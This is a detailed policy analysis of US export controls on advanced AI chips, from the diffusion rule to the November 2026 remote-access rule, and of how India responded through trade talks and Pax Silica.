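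BIS confirmed only on 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement had remained in force throughout, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). It also told genuine data centre operators that they could keep using chips they already had, which suggests that it expected some subsidiaries to have bought chips during the year of confusion. There is no public estimate of how many did. A rule about a buyer's parent company addresses this problem without limiting Indian or Malaysian buyers.

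Renting was a larger gap than smuggling because it was generally legal until November 2026. Using projections from SemiAnalysis, CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027, nearly a fifth of the country's total. If half of that capacity served AI chips, and each H100 needed about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, ByteDance could run about 220,000 H100s there. This rough calculation suggests that ByteDance's legal leases in Malaysia alone could provide a third as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

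Remote chip rental is well documented, but its total scale is not. Epoch AI left rented chips out of its estimate, and BIS gave no figure when it restricted remote access, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

Chip rental by Chinese customers also gives the US government a stronger reason to involve third states than subsidiaries do. The chips belong to a local operator, who may have bought them lawfully and never moved them, so the US government can reach the Chinese customer only by regulating that operator. It can do this with a rule about customers, without a national quota. The November 2026 rule includes a customer restriction, although BIS also added licence requirements for five countries, citing diversion risks.

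### Keeping the largest clusters close to home

The Biden administration openly argued for keeping the most advanced AI development in the United States and allied countries. The White House wrote that it was essential not to "offshore this critical technology" and listed "keeping frontier training at home" among the benefits of the diffusion rule.

The limits were partly about security. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that advanced models could help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support powerful cyberattacks. On this view, a large cluster of chips is a risk in any country, because someone might steal the models trained there or use them for harm. BIS also cited a 2018 law under which national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science and technology, which means a lead over all other countries, including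 friendly ones.

Companies had commercial reasons to build data centres abroad. CSIS noted that they look for cheap electricity, few obstacles to construction and financial incentives. It also noted that Malaysia's data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. Most of the world's capacity was still in the United States, so the administration was acting on a predicted loss rather than an actual one. CSIS concluded that the aim was to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the most advanced models.

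### Using chips as leverage

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Lennart Heim (2025) of the research organisation RAND described computing power as a "strategic leverage point" for shaping how AI spreads around the world. Heim saw the diffusion rule as an attempt to keep the United States and its partners in the lead, manage security risks, and let other countries benefit from AI, three aims that seem to conflict. The US government can attach conditions to the supply of chips because AI developers need them in large numbers and US rules cover nearly all the best ones.

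Under the diffusion rule, governments had to align their policies with Washington's to double their chip allocation, and companies had to break with Chinese suppliers to gain validated status. These conditions were partly about China, but they would have changed the policies of third states and the purchases of their companies.

This kind of leverage depends on buyers having no good alternative. CSIS expected it to last only as long as complying cost less than switching, other chips remained too inefficient, and China's AI industry developed more slowly than Washington expected.

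### Objections and replies

Nvidia was the most prominent corporate critic of the diffusion rule, according to the research company Kharon. On the day BIS released the rule, Nvidia argued that it overreached by putting ordinary computing technology under government control, and that it would weaken US competitiveness without making the country safer. Rhodium Group also considered the rule highly interventionist but acknowledged that it would give BIS leverage over data centre operators.

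Defenders replied that few buyers would notice the limits, since most orders would be small enough to be exempt and most AI data centre capacity was already in the favoured group. That is a fair answer for a small buyer such as a university hospital in Chile, but a poor one for India or Malaysia, which planned about 3,000 and 3,500 megawatts of data centre capacity. CSIS added that telling countries they were unlikely to lead in AI is very different from telling them "you are not allowed to try".

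Critics also doubted that BIS could enforce a worldwide system when it struggled to enforce the existing one. CNAS noted that smuggling US technology to China had rarely led to penalties, and CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* found that evasion was probably more common than people suspected. But weak enforcement is also an argument for quotas, because if BIS cannot track every chip, it can still limit how many spare chips are in circulation. CSIS interpreted the country caps this way in an earlier paper.

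The disagreement is about whether to limit the quantity of chips exported or supervise exports more closely. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline* favoured supervision, proposing that the US government certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies. Much of the known diversion involves a few very large buyers and sellers, so closer supervision of large sales seems likely to stop more diversion for each honest customer affected. But it would do nothing to keep the largest computing clusters in the United States, so officials who cared most about that had reason to prefer quotas.

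Oracle objected to the rule over lost sales. Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president, published three posts against it between December 2024 and February 2025, arguing among other things that it would let Chinese competitors take over foreign markets. Oracle had a direct interest, because the 7 per cent limit threatened its plans in Malaysia.

The counterargument is that much of the demand would have moved elsewhere. CSIS expected Australia to gain most among the favoured allies, and customers in the middle tier to turn to large US cloud companies with universal validated status, to which Nvidia could still have sold chips. The losses would have fallen more heavily on operators that had already committed money to countries under the limits than on Nvidia, since those operators would have had to repay loans on data centres they could not fill.

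In January 2025, European Commission members Maroš Šefčovič and Henna Virkkunen objected to the limits, saying that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Rhodium Group pointed out that the tiers also split the EU's single market. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to bitterly resent their tier because they had supported US security policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

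Defenders could answer that the tiers reflected countries' safeguards rather than their friendship with the US. Chips can still reach China through a loyal ally with weak export enforcement, and CSIS thought that US officials had applied such a test. But this defence would be more convincing if BIS had published the scores. CSIS recommended that Washington set clear requirements for promotion to the favoured group and create an intermediate tier for countries with large data centre investments.

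The Trump administration accepted much of the criticism. When BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, it said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", Kharon reported. BIS still aimed to stop China from getting chips through third states, and issued new guidance on that the same week.

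## What replaced the diffusion rule, and who is limited now?

The Commerce Department abandoned the diffusion rule two days before sellers had to start complying with it and promised a replacement, which took eighteen months. Meanwhile, the old rule stayed in the regulations, BIS relied on parts of it and ignored the rest, and the administration drafted and then withdrew a successor. The rule that replaced it in November 2026 has no quotas. It restricts chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies at large scale and requires licences for five countries where BIS had not previously enforced a licence requirement.

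### The guidance of May 2025

BIS issued three pieces of guidance with its announcement of 13 May 2025. One concerned Huawei, whose Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably designed or made these chips with US technology and without the necessary licence, so anyone who bought or used one, in any country, risked breaking US law. In its first press release, BIS went further and said that using an Ascend chip anywhere in the world violated US export controls, but it soon softened the wording. Under either version, an Indian or Malaysian operator that could not get enough Nvidia chips now faced a legal risk if it bought Chinese ones instead.

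The second document listed signs of diversion for sellers to watch for, such as a customer that cannot show its data centre has enough power and cooling for the chips it has ordered.

The third dealt with Chinese companies that train models on chips owned by others. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), BIS determined that such training could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A seller might therefore need a licence if it knew, or had reason to know, that its chips would be used to train a model for a Chinese company and that the model would serve one of those purposes.

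The second half of that test weakened the restriction. A data centre in Malaysia could still rent thousands of H100s to a Chinese online retailer, because the operator would rarely have reason to think the retailer's model was meant for an intelligence service.

### A rule that stayed on the books

The US government announced that it would repeal the diffusion rule, but the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations more than a year later, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Sending an H100 to any country still formally required a licence, but Covington explained that BIS enforced only the narrower country test of 2023.

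India again needed no licence, but this depended on BIS's promise not to enforce the worldwide requirement. BIS could have resumed enforcement without changing the regulations.

BIS had disowned the diffusion rule, but according to its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), it was still enforcing the rule's worldwide provision, but only for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

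BIS found a second use for the provision in the UAE. On 10 July 2026 it moved the country from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the move to the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing diversion. Under the 2023 test, any buyer in the UAE without a Chinese parent could then have imported H100s freely. BIS evidently did not want that, and Covington reported that the agency would keep requiring licences there under the worldwide provision, except for buyers on a new list of approved organisations.

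India and the UAE now share a column in the country chart but face different rules on AI chips, so the UAE's access can't be determined from its country group alone.

### Easier terms for China, and a draft for everyone else

In January 2026, BIS also relaxed its policy towards China itself by introducing case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its B200 does not. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, with more and faster memory.

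The conditions are strict. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists a certificate that the United States has enough of the chips, independent laboratory tests, and checks on the Chinese buyer's customers and protections against unauthorised remote access. The law firm Pillsbury adds that the laboratory may test a sample from each batch but must do so in the United States, and that no entity headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country may control it.

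A seller's total shipments of a product to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 300,000 H200s to US customers, for example, it could apply to send up to 150,000 to China. Those chips would provide three times the computing power that the diffusion rule would have let unapproved buyers in India license over three years. The comparison slightly overstates China's access, because BIS can still refuse any of these applications, whereas it would have presumed approval for India's. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that third states faced limits only because China faced stricter ones.

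In February 2026 administration officials circulated a draft that would again have required licences for chip exports worldwide. It reportedly tied approval of the largest orders to investment in US data centres or to assurances from the buyer's government. The administration withdrew the draft on 13 March, so it never took effect.

The demand for government assurances came from the diffusion rule. The investment condition was new, and it has little to do with diversion, since building a data centre in the United States does not make a company less able to resell chips elsewhere. Washington has since sought such investment country by country. When BIS eased the controls on the UAE, it noted that the country had reaffirmed a commitment to match its own data centre investments with investments in the United States.

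### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally replaced the diffusion rule. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the government's terminology, but the chips are the same.

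The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The officials who process applications from foreign governments and data centre operators may therefore no longer be the ones who decide the policy.

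The central provision requires a seller to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the seller knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies that are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. BIS will review applications case by case.

Renting out computing power is still not an export in itself. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that BIS narrowed its 2009 position without wholly reversing it. The licence applies to the hardware, and the customer's nationality is one factor in whether it is required. On its face, the requirement does not cover a data centre in Virginia that buys its chips in the US and rents them to a Chinese customer, because nobody has exported the chips.

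The new test is much easier to fail than the one in the May 2025 guidance. A sale now fails if the customer is Chinese and the volume is large, whether or not the seller knows of any link to weapons or intelligence services.

### How one data centre would fall under it

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. With their share of cooling, they would draw roughly one megawatt. Suppose an Indian operator in Navi Mumbai orders 2,000 H100s, which needs no licence if all its customers are Indian. It then considers renting some of them to the Bengaluru subsidiary of a Chinese technology company.

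| What the Chinese-owned customer rents | Computing power (million TPP) | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 600 H100s at one site | 9.5 | No |
| 800 H100s at one site | 12.6 | Yes |
| 350 B200s at one site | 12.6 | Yes |
| 400 H100s at each of two linked sites | 12.6 together | Yes |
| 400 H100s at each of two unconnected sites | 6.3 each | No |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains the provision behind the two rows about pairs of sites. The provision treats data centres as one if their operator has networked them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The firm suggested that companies with several sites consider keeping the computing power they sell to Chinese customers separate from the rest.

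If the Chinese customer takes 800 of the 2,000 chips, the Indian operator would need a licence for all 2,000. As worded, the requirement covers all chips destined for a data centre that serves Chinese companies above the threshold, including chips those companies don't use. The operator would also need a licence for any chips it later ordered for the same site, even those meant for an Indian bank.

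An operator may need a licence even after it has bought its chips. For example, one that bought chips for Indian customers in 2027 would need a licence if it took on a large Chinese customer in 2028, even though the chips had not moved. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies even to an owner that had no part in the original sale.

A controlled chip stays under the rule even after a manufacturer in another country builds it into a server. The usual allowance, which exempts foreign products with only a small share of US parts from US jurisdiction, does not apply.

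BIS's summary is unclear about whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all customers combined. It refers in one place to significant computing power for "an entity" with a Chinese headquarters and in another for "companies". The Navi Mumbai operator could rent 700 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies if the threshold applies to each customer, but not if it applies to the total. Morrison Foerster describes the 12 million as an aggregate, and a cautious operator would count all such customers together.

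Identifying the customers is even harder. BIS expects data centres, chip exporters and chip manufacturers to investigate direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in Macau or a D:5 country. If a company has moved its head office from Shenzhen to Singapore but kept its Chinese shareholders, the licence depends on where the headquarters is, but the duty to investigate extends to ownership. "Knowledge" in US export law includes having reason to know, so an operator cannot protect itself by not asking.

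### What the threshold catches

The threshold of 760 H100s is low. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, that many chips would need more than ten years to reach the diffusion rule's training threshold of 10^26 operations. The diffusion rule would have let any company outside the embargoed group buy more than twice as many chips each year without a licence. BIS refers to both training and running models, and evidently wants to restrict both. On the rough figures given earlier, the computing power that ByteDance might rent in Malaysia by 2027 is nearly 300 times the 760-chip threshold.

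A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and have 7,000 in total without any operator crossing the threshold. It could use them to serve a finished model, since each question needs only a few chips at one site, but it could not easily train one large model across them because training needs chips that exchange data constantly over fast links. The rule should therefore hinder Chinese training abroad more than Chinese AI services, provided that operators comply.

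BIS entirely exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what each user sees, on the ground that it does not pose the same threat. TikTok's feed is such a system, and ByteDance, which runs TikTok, is one of the largest Chinese renters. The exemption lets operators keep a good deal of ordinary business, but it is difficult for them to verify that customers are complying with it, because the same H100s can be used to rank videos or train a language model.

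Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, so whether they meet the deadline depends partly on how fast the US government processes applications. Morrison Foerster also found in the rule "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators that relied on BIS's 2009 opinion may therefore face legal risk over past deployments as well as restrictions on future orders.

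### Licences for five countries

Under the second main provision, advanced AI chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. According to BIS, these countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion.

The public record, including the Megaspeed affair and Singapore's fraud prosecution, supports that judgement for Malaysia and Singapore. BIS's summary does not give evidence for each country, and none of the main smuggling cases described earlier ran through Brazil. India is not among the five, although a company had reportedly shipped more than a thousand advanced servers from there to Russia. BIS may have unpublished intelligence that explains the selection. But the list has the same weakness as the missile lists of 2023 and the tiers of 2025, because a government on it cannot see which score it would have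 to improve.

Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent do not need this licence if the exporter files certain reports through a procedure BIS has set up. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian, Japanese or German company would have to apply for one. In its middle tier, the diffusion rule had offered its most generous terms to companies from the US and 18 allied countries, but the new exemption excludes companies from those allies.

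The exemption applies only to the destination licence. If Microsoft rented more than 12 million TPP in Johor to Chinese companies, it would need a licence under the customer test like any other operator.

For small local buyers in these countries, the new rule is stricter than the one it replaced. A Malaysian university could have bought 200 H100s under the diffusion rule's small-order exemption, which BIS has removed with the rest of the scheme. Morrison Foerster mentions only one of the diffusion rule's licence exceptions as surviving, the one for manufacturing supply chains. The university now has to apply for a licence or rent chips from a US company. A large Malaysian operator, however, no longer faces a national quota, and nothing in BIS's summary limits how many chips a licence can cover.

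The five governments responded in different ways, as a later section describes.

### Pressure on governments

The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS's summary gives no criteria for adding them. A government outside the list therefore has reason to avoid becoming known as a route to China, even if US rules place no requirements on its companies today.

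BIS also threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule with consequences including restrictions on imports into the United States, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. BIS could put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily bar them from receiving exports.

Washington had not carried out any of these threats against a country when it issued the rule. But they go further than the diffusion rule, which would have doubled the allocations of governments that cooperated, because they put uncooperative governments' trade in other goods at risk. Singapore, which does not generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, would have to decide whether that position amounts to tolerating evasion. India would risk losing the A:5 status it took two decades to reach, and with it licence-free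 access to many goods unrelated to AI.

How seriously to take this depends on what "tolerate" means, and BIS's summary does not define it. A government that ignored a known smuggling ring would presumably qualify. A government that merely lacks a law against renting chips to Chinese companies, as most do, is a much less clear case.

### Chip designers

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 affects companies that design chips and have others make them. Chip manufacturers and packaging companies must presume that a chip made with an advanced process is a controlled AI chip for data centres unless they can show otherwise. The presumption is meant to stop a Chinese designer from ordering AI chips in Taiwan through a front company.

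BIS now allows fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. Since 19 November, those countries have included the five new ones. A Singapore start-up that designs an advanced processor for a harmless purpose may therefore find it harder to have the chip made, even if it has no interest in buying AI chips. The change does not affect an Indian designer with an Indian parent, because India is not one of the countries that need a licence. It may affect an Indian designer whose parent is in one of those countries, since Morrison Foerster notes that the affected routes depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

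### The formal end of the diffusion rule

The November rule also deleted most of the diffusion rule from the regulations, including the worldwide licence requirement and the control on exporting the weights of closed models. An Indian company that trains a very large model on Nvidia chips no longer has to fear that a revived US rule will stop it from sending the weights abroad. However, the foreign direct product rule still applies worldwide, so BIS can impose a licence requirement on a third state without first extending US jurisdiction.

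Far fewer countries face limits than the diffusion rule envisaged. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel, which the rule put in its middle tier in January 2025, need no licence for an ordinary purchase. India faces roughly the same rules as at the end of 2024, plus the customer test. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil are worse off than they were then, because BIS had not previously enforced a licence requirement for ordinary buyers in any of them.

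### Who needs a licence today

The table shows how the rules apply in early December 2026 to a locally owned buyer that wants H100s for its own use and is not on the Entity List. It uses the country test that BIS restored in November, plus the five additions. India and Switzerland are in A:5 and in no D group. Pakistan and Saudi Arabia are in D:4, and neither is in A:5 or A:6. These four countries' groups come from BIS's existing charts, and none of the changes described above moved them.

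In every row, a buyer also needs a licence if its parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the buyer is, and a data centre needs one if it provides such companies with more than 12 million TPP.

| Country | Licence needed for H100s? | Terms and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| India | No | None needed |
| Switzerland | No | None needed |
| Pakistan | Yes | BIS's 2023 policy presumes approval |
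| Saudi Arabia | Yes | BIS's 2023 policy presumes approval |
| UAE | Yes, unless the buyer and all users are on the approved list | The list includes the UAE government, two local companies and eight US ones |
| Malaysia | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | US-headquartered buyers are exempt if the exporter reports the sale |
| Singapore | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | US-headquartered buyers are exempt if the exporter reports the sale |
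| China | Yes | Case-by-case review for chips up to the H200's class that meet the January 2026 conditions; presumption of denial for stronger ones |

The UAE's row is the least settled. It rests on the July 2026 rule, which relied partly on the worldwide requirement that BIS deleted four months later. Neither BIS's summary of the November rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes mentions the UAE, so the July arrangement presumably continues. Covington reports that its approvals for the two local companies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, will expire on 6 April 2027 unless they have become US companies by then.

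## How did India respond?

On 16 January 2025, three days after BIS issued the diffusion rule, unnamed Indian officials told reporters that several ministries were studying it, including those for commerce and for electronics and information technology. Republic World's *Government Evaluates Impact of US AI Chip Restrictions on India's AI Vision* (2025) quoted them as saying only, "We are evaluating the impact." Another unnamed official told the Economic Times that the electronics ministry and India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, had already assessed the rule and that it was "not an immediate crisis", according to Outlook Business' *Will American curbs on AI chip exports hurt India's AI mission*. The official said India would raise the matter through iCET, an India–US arrangement for talks on critical and emerging technology, which Doval led for India.

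Neither report named a minister or cited a document, so they show what some officials thought and not necessarily what the government had decided.

Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, said the controls might not affect India much in the short term, but uncertainty over licences and trade negotiations could hold back large AI hardware projects. According to Republic World, he also pointed out that the rule's 120-day delay gave the incoming Trump administration time to change it.

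Press reports disagreed on the size of the limit. Hsiao, in *India faces AI chip hurdle as US export controls test tech ties*, wrote that countries in India's tier could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced GPUs, but that figure was the 2027 ceiling for a single approved company. Other reports used 50,000, the allocation shared by all of a country's unapproved buyers. Whether the rule looks mild or severe depends on which figure is used. Hsiao also reported concern that the controls would strain US–India relations while India was keeping its ties with Russia.

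### Would the limits have held India back?

Those who expected little harm compared the limits with what the Indian government planned to install. The IndiaAI Mission, a five-year public programme, subsidises computing time on privately owned chips. Sahu and Rao put its goal at 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs nationwide, far below the caps. They also noted that the world's largest publicly known AI cluster, xAI's Colossus, then had 100,000 H100s. One approved Indian company could in theory have built a cluster three times that size by 2027.

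The Mission might have needed few licences. Fourteen companies had won bids to supply it with GPUs by October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). If each had a separate parent company and used its full small-order exemption of 1,700 H100-equivalents, they could have imported 23,800 a year without licences, more than the Mission's original goal. In practice, the big suppliers would have needed licences and the small ones would not have used their full exemption.

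The opposing view, which Chaudhuri and Mohanty described as the predominant one in India, was that the rule would stop US companies from building as much private data-centre capacity there as they wanted. The semiconductor executive they cited expected India to exceed the 50,000 cap soon, because demand was growing for new chips to run finished models and AI agents. The executive was also worried about the 7 per cent limit on US cloud companies. A related fear was that capital and skilled engineers would go to the favoured countries instead.

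Events since then allow a rough test of both views. By August 2026, the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing, totalling about 9.3 million GPU hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). About 1,060 GPUs running continuously for a year would supply that many hours, and a single company could have imported more GPUs than that without a licence.

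The number of chips installed for the Mission is harder to establish. One figure, "45k GPUs", comes only from the web address of Organiser's *India unveils 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs. 1.64lakh crore* (2026). If it is right and all the chips were H100s, they would have fitted within the country allocation even without the exemption. If all were B200s, they would equal about 102,500 H100s, while the whole allocation plus two years of small orders by 14 companies would have covered 97,600. Even on this high estimate, the public programme would only just have reached the limit by the end of 2026, though with nothing left for anyone else.

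Private plans are many times larger. In October 2025 Google announced a one-gigawatt AI data centre in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, and said it would invest $15 billion over five years (Aryan, 2026, *India, US to ramp up trade in GPUs and data centre infrastructure*). The conglomerate Reliance Industries has promised about $107 billion over seven years, including a gigawatt-scale AI hub, and the Adani Group plans to invest $100 billion in data centres by 2035, according to the Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026).

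The chip counts in the table assume the earlier rough figure of 1.4 kilowatts per H100. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the totals for the two private sites could be higher, but not all of a site's power goes to AI chips.

| Project | Size | H100-equivalents | Limit under the diffusion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission, goal in January 2025 | 10,000–18,000 GPUs | 10,000–18,000 if all were H100s | 50,000 for the country to 2027, plus small orders |
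| IndiaAI Mission, if it has 45,000 GPUs | 45,000 GPUs | 45,000 (all H100s) to 102,500 (all B200s) | The same |
| Google, Visakhapatnam | 1 gigawatt | About 700,000 at full power | 7% of Google's worldwide computing power |
| Reliance, AI hub | About 1 gigawatt | About 700,000 at full power | 320,000 in 2027, if BIS approved Reliance |

Google would have needed 10 million H100-equivalents worldwide to put 700,000 in India under the 7 per cent limit, or about 5 million if only half the site's power served AI chips. Designing its own AI chips would not have exempted Google, because BIS counted any chip above the control threshold, whoever made it. Reliance would have reached its ceiling at about 450 megawatts, less than half the planned hub's capacity.

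But neither site will be full by 2027, when the published ceilings ended, and BIS might have raised them. The 7 per cent limit had no end date, so it was the greater threat to such projects. Lenders would also have had to finance data centres without knowing how many chips the centres would be allowed to hold in 2028, a concern close to Chandak's.

It is much less clear that Indian AI developers would have suffered. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* (October 2026) counts over $300 billion in data centre commitments to India in the previous year, but finds that Indian customers leave much of the country's computing power unused even at subsidised prices. Rhodium expects the new data centres mainly to serve foreign cloud businesses. By contrast, Bhandari's *India Signs the Pax Silica* (2026) calls raw computing power a key constraint on Indian models.

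Both could be true if India has many idle chips scattered among providers but few large clusters on which to train a big model. The number of GPU hours approved by August 2026 fits Rhodium Group's account better. Ten thousand GPUs could supply that many hours in about six weeks. (The providers also sell time to commercial customers, whom the government's figures may leave out.)

The limits would have done little harm to the government's programme but substantial harm to the largest private plans, so each side of the debate was partly right. They would mostly have hurt India's business of hosting computers for foreigners, and later than the critics expected. The investment boom does not show whether capital would have gone elsewhere under the rule, because most of the commitments came after BIS had dropped it. There are no comparable figures for engineers.

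### TRUST and the April 2025 proposals

India first had a chance to raise the matter with the new administration on 13 February 2025, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi met President Trump at the White House. The two leaders launched TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology) and promised in a joint statement to work with companies on a "U.S.-India Roadmap on Accelerating AI Infrastructure". According to Chaudhuri and Mohanty, the aims were to build more US-origin AI infrastructure in India, remove obstacles to financing and powering it, and support new models and applications.

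Sellers were due to start complying with the diffusion rule three months later, and the rule worked against the first aim. On 10 April, Carnegie India convened officials from both countries, along with companies, lawyers and researchers, to discuss this. The meeting was not a formal negotiation. Participants accepted the rule's purpose, which they described as preventing chip trafficking and the movement of AI training to hostile countries, but generally agreed that BIS should revise the rule. They wanted caps that reflected a country's population, its use of AI and its "friendliness" to the United States. They also asked for simpler compliance, arguing that most of the companies concerned already had safeguards.

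India would naturally prefer a cap based on population, but Washington would have found it hard to accept population as the only criterion. At Switzerland's ratio of one licensed H100-equivalent for every 180 residents, India would have been entitled to nearly eight million. A cap based on friendliness would have been risky for India, because friendliness is difficult to measure and the cap might have fallen just when Indian companies were placing orders. Four months later, the Trump administration was penalising India for buying Russian oil.

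Most of the meeting's other recommendations concerned problems inside India, such as unreliable power, slow approvals and expensive finance. These problems have outlasted the quotas. Rhodium Group found that a typical Indian data centre project can require 30 to 40 separate approvals, and that India wasted 11 per cent of its solar generation in the second quarter of 2026 because the grid could not carry it.

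The Commerce Department announced the end of the diffusion rule three weeks after Carnegie India published the recommendations. India deserves little of the credit, because Nvidia, Oracle and the European Commission had all objected to the rule, and the withdrawal applied to every country in the middle tier. India had planned to negotiate a better position within the tier system, but the withdrawal made that plan moot.

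### Tariffs, Russian oil and a sentence about GPUs

Relations deteriorated soon afterwards. On 27 August 2025 the United States put an extra 25 per cent duty on Indian goods, bringing the overall rate to 50 per cent, because India was importing Russian oil, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (*President Trump lowers IEEPA based tariffs on India and announces framework*, 2026). Raja Mohan writes in *India and the United States* (2026) that Trump's involvement in the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025 had revived an old Indian suspicion that Washington favoured Pakistan.

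The United States does not appear to have used chips as leverage in this dispute. It could easily have done so by enforcing the diffusion rule's licence requirement, which remained in the regulations. Indian buyers still needed no licence while Indian exporters of clothing and leather paid the higher duty. Google announced its Visakhapatnam data centre about seven weeks after the duty took effect.

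India and the US announced a framework for an interim trade agreement in February 2026. Trump removed the oil-related duty, and the framework provided for a further cut to 18 per cent. Reuters, in The News' *Interim trade framework released as India, US restart broader bilateral trade talks* (2026), described the duty as scrapped, but Thompson Hine says Trump suspended it indefinitely, which would make it easier to bring back. Reuters reported that the two sides still had to negotiate the agreement itself.

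The White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026) mentions chips in one sentence, which says the two countries will "significantly increase trade in technology products, including Graphics Processing Units (GPUs)". The Press Information Bureau's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), the Indian government's copy, has the same wording. The statement gives no quantity or date and does not commit to keeping Indian buyers free of licence requirements.

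The sentence directly follows India's stated intention to buy $500 billion worth of US energy, aircraft, technology and other goods over five years. The framework therefore presents GPUs as something India will buy to increase US exports, much like coking coal, rather than as a privilege that Washington is granting.

India made the only specific promise to remove a barrier to computing hardware. It agreed to eliminate import licensing procedures that delay or restrict US information and communication technology goods, a category that would normally include servers. The two governments also agreed to cooperate on export controls and on reviews of foreign investment, but the statement gives no details.

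### Did India pay for access to chips?

The public record does not show an exchange between the United States and India. Washington had little to offer, because Indian companies could already buy all the chips they could afford. India might have wanted a guarantee that this would continue, but the framework does not contain one. The two governments could have reached a private understanding, although their later behaviour can be explained without one.

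The strongest argument that India made a trade is that it exchanged concessions for general goodwill, rather than for chips specifically, and that this goodwill makes new chip limits less likely. India offered purchases, easier imports and closer cooperation on export controls, and it received lower tariffs and language that treated it as a technology partner. The two governments also committed to setting rules of origin, which decide whether a product counts as Indian, and Bhandari thought the strict wording would strengthen India's reputation as a trustworthy partner.

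India has made its largest AI concessions to companies. Rhodium Group describes a 20-year tax holiday for data centres, with further help from state governments on land, power and duties. These measures would attract foreign cloud companies under any export rule. They may also become unpopular, because state governments have justified their part of the help by promising jobs that data centres cannot deliver.

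### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI. India was absent when the first members signed its declaration in December 2025, which raised worries in India that the country had missed an opportunity. In January 2026 the US ambassador, Sergio Gor, said India would receive an invitation. India signed on 20 February in New Delhi. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) described this as another sign of India and the US "resetting ties after a turbulent year".

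Commentators disagree about the group's purpose. Raja Mohan describes it as a practical coalition to reduce dependence on China by securing the quartz, polysilicon and critical minerals that chipmakers need. Bhandari thinks it has always been about AI and notes that the declaration mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors once. The difference matters to India because India has more to offer as a market and a source of engineers than as a manufacturer of advanced chips.

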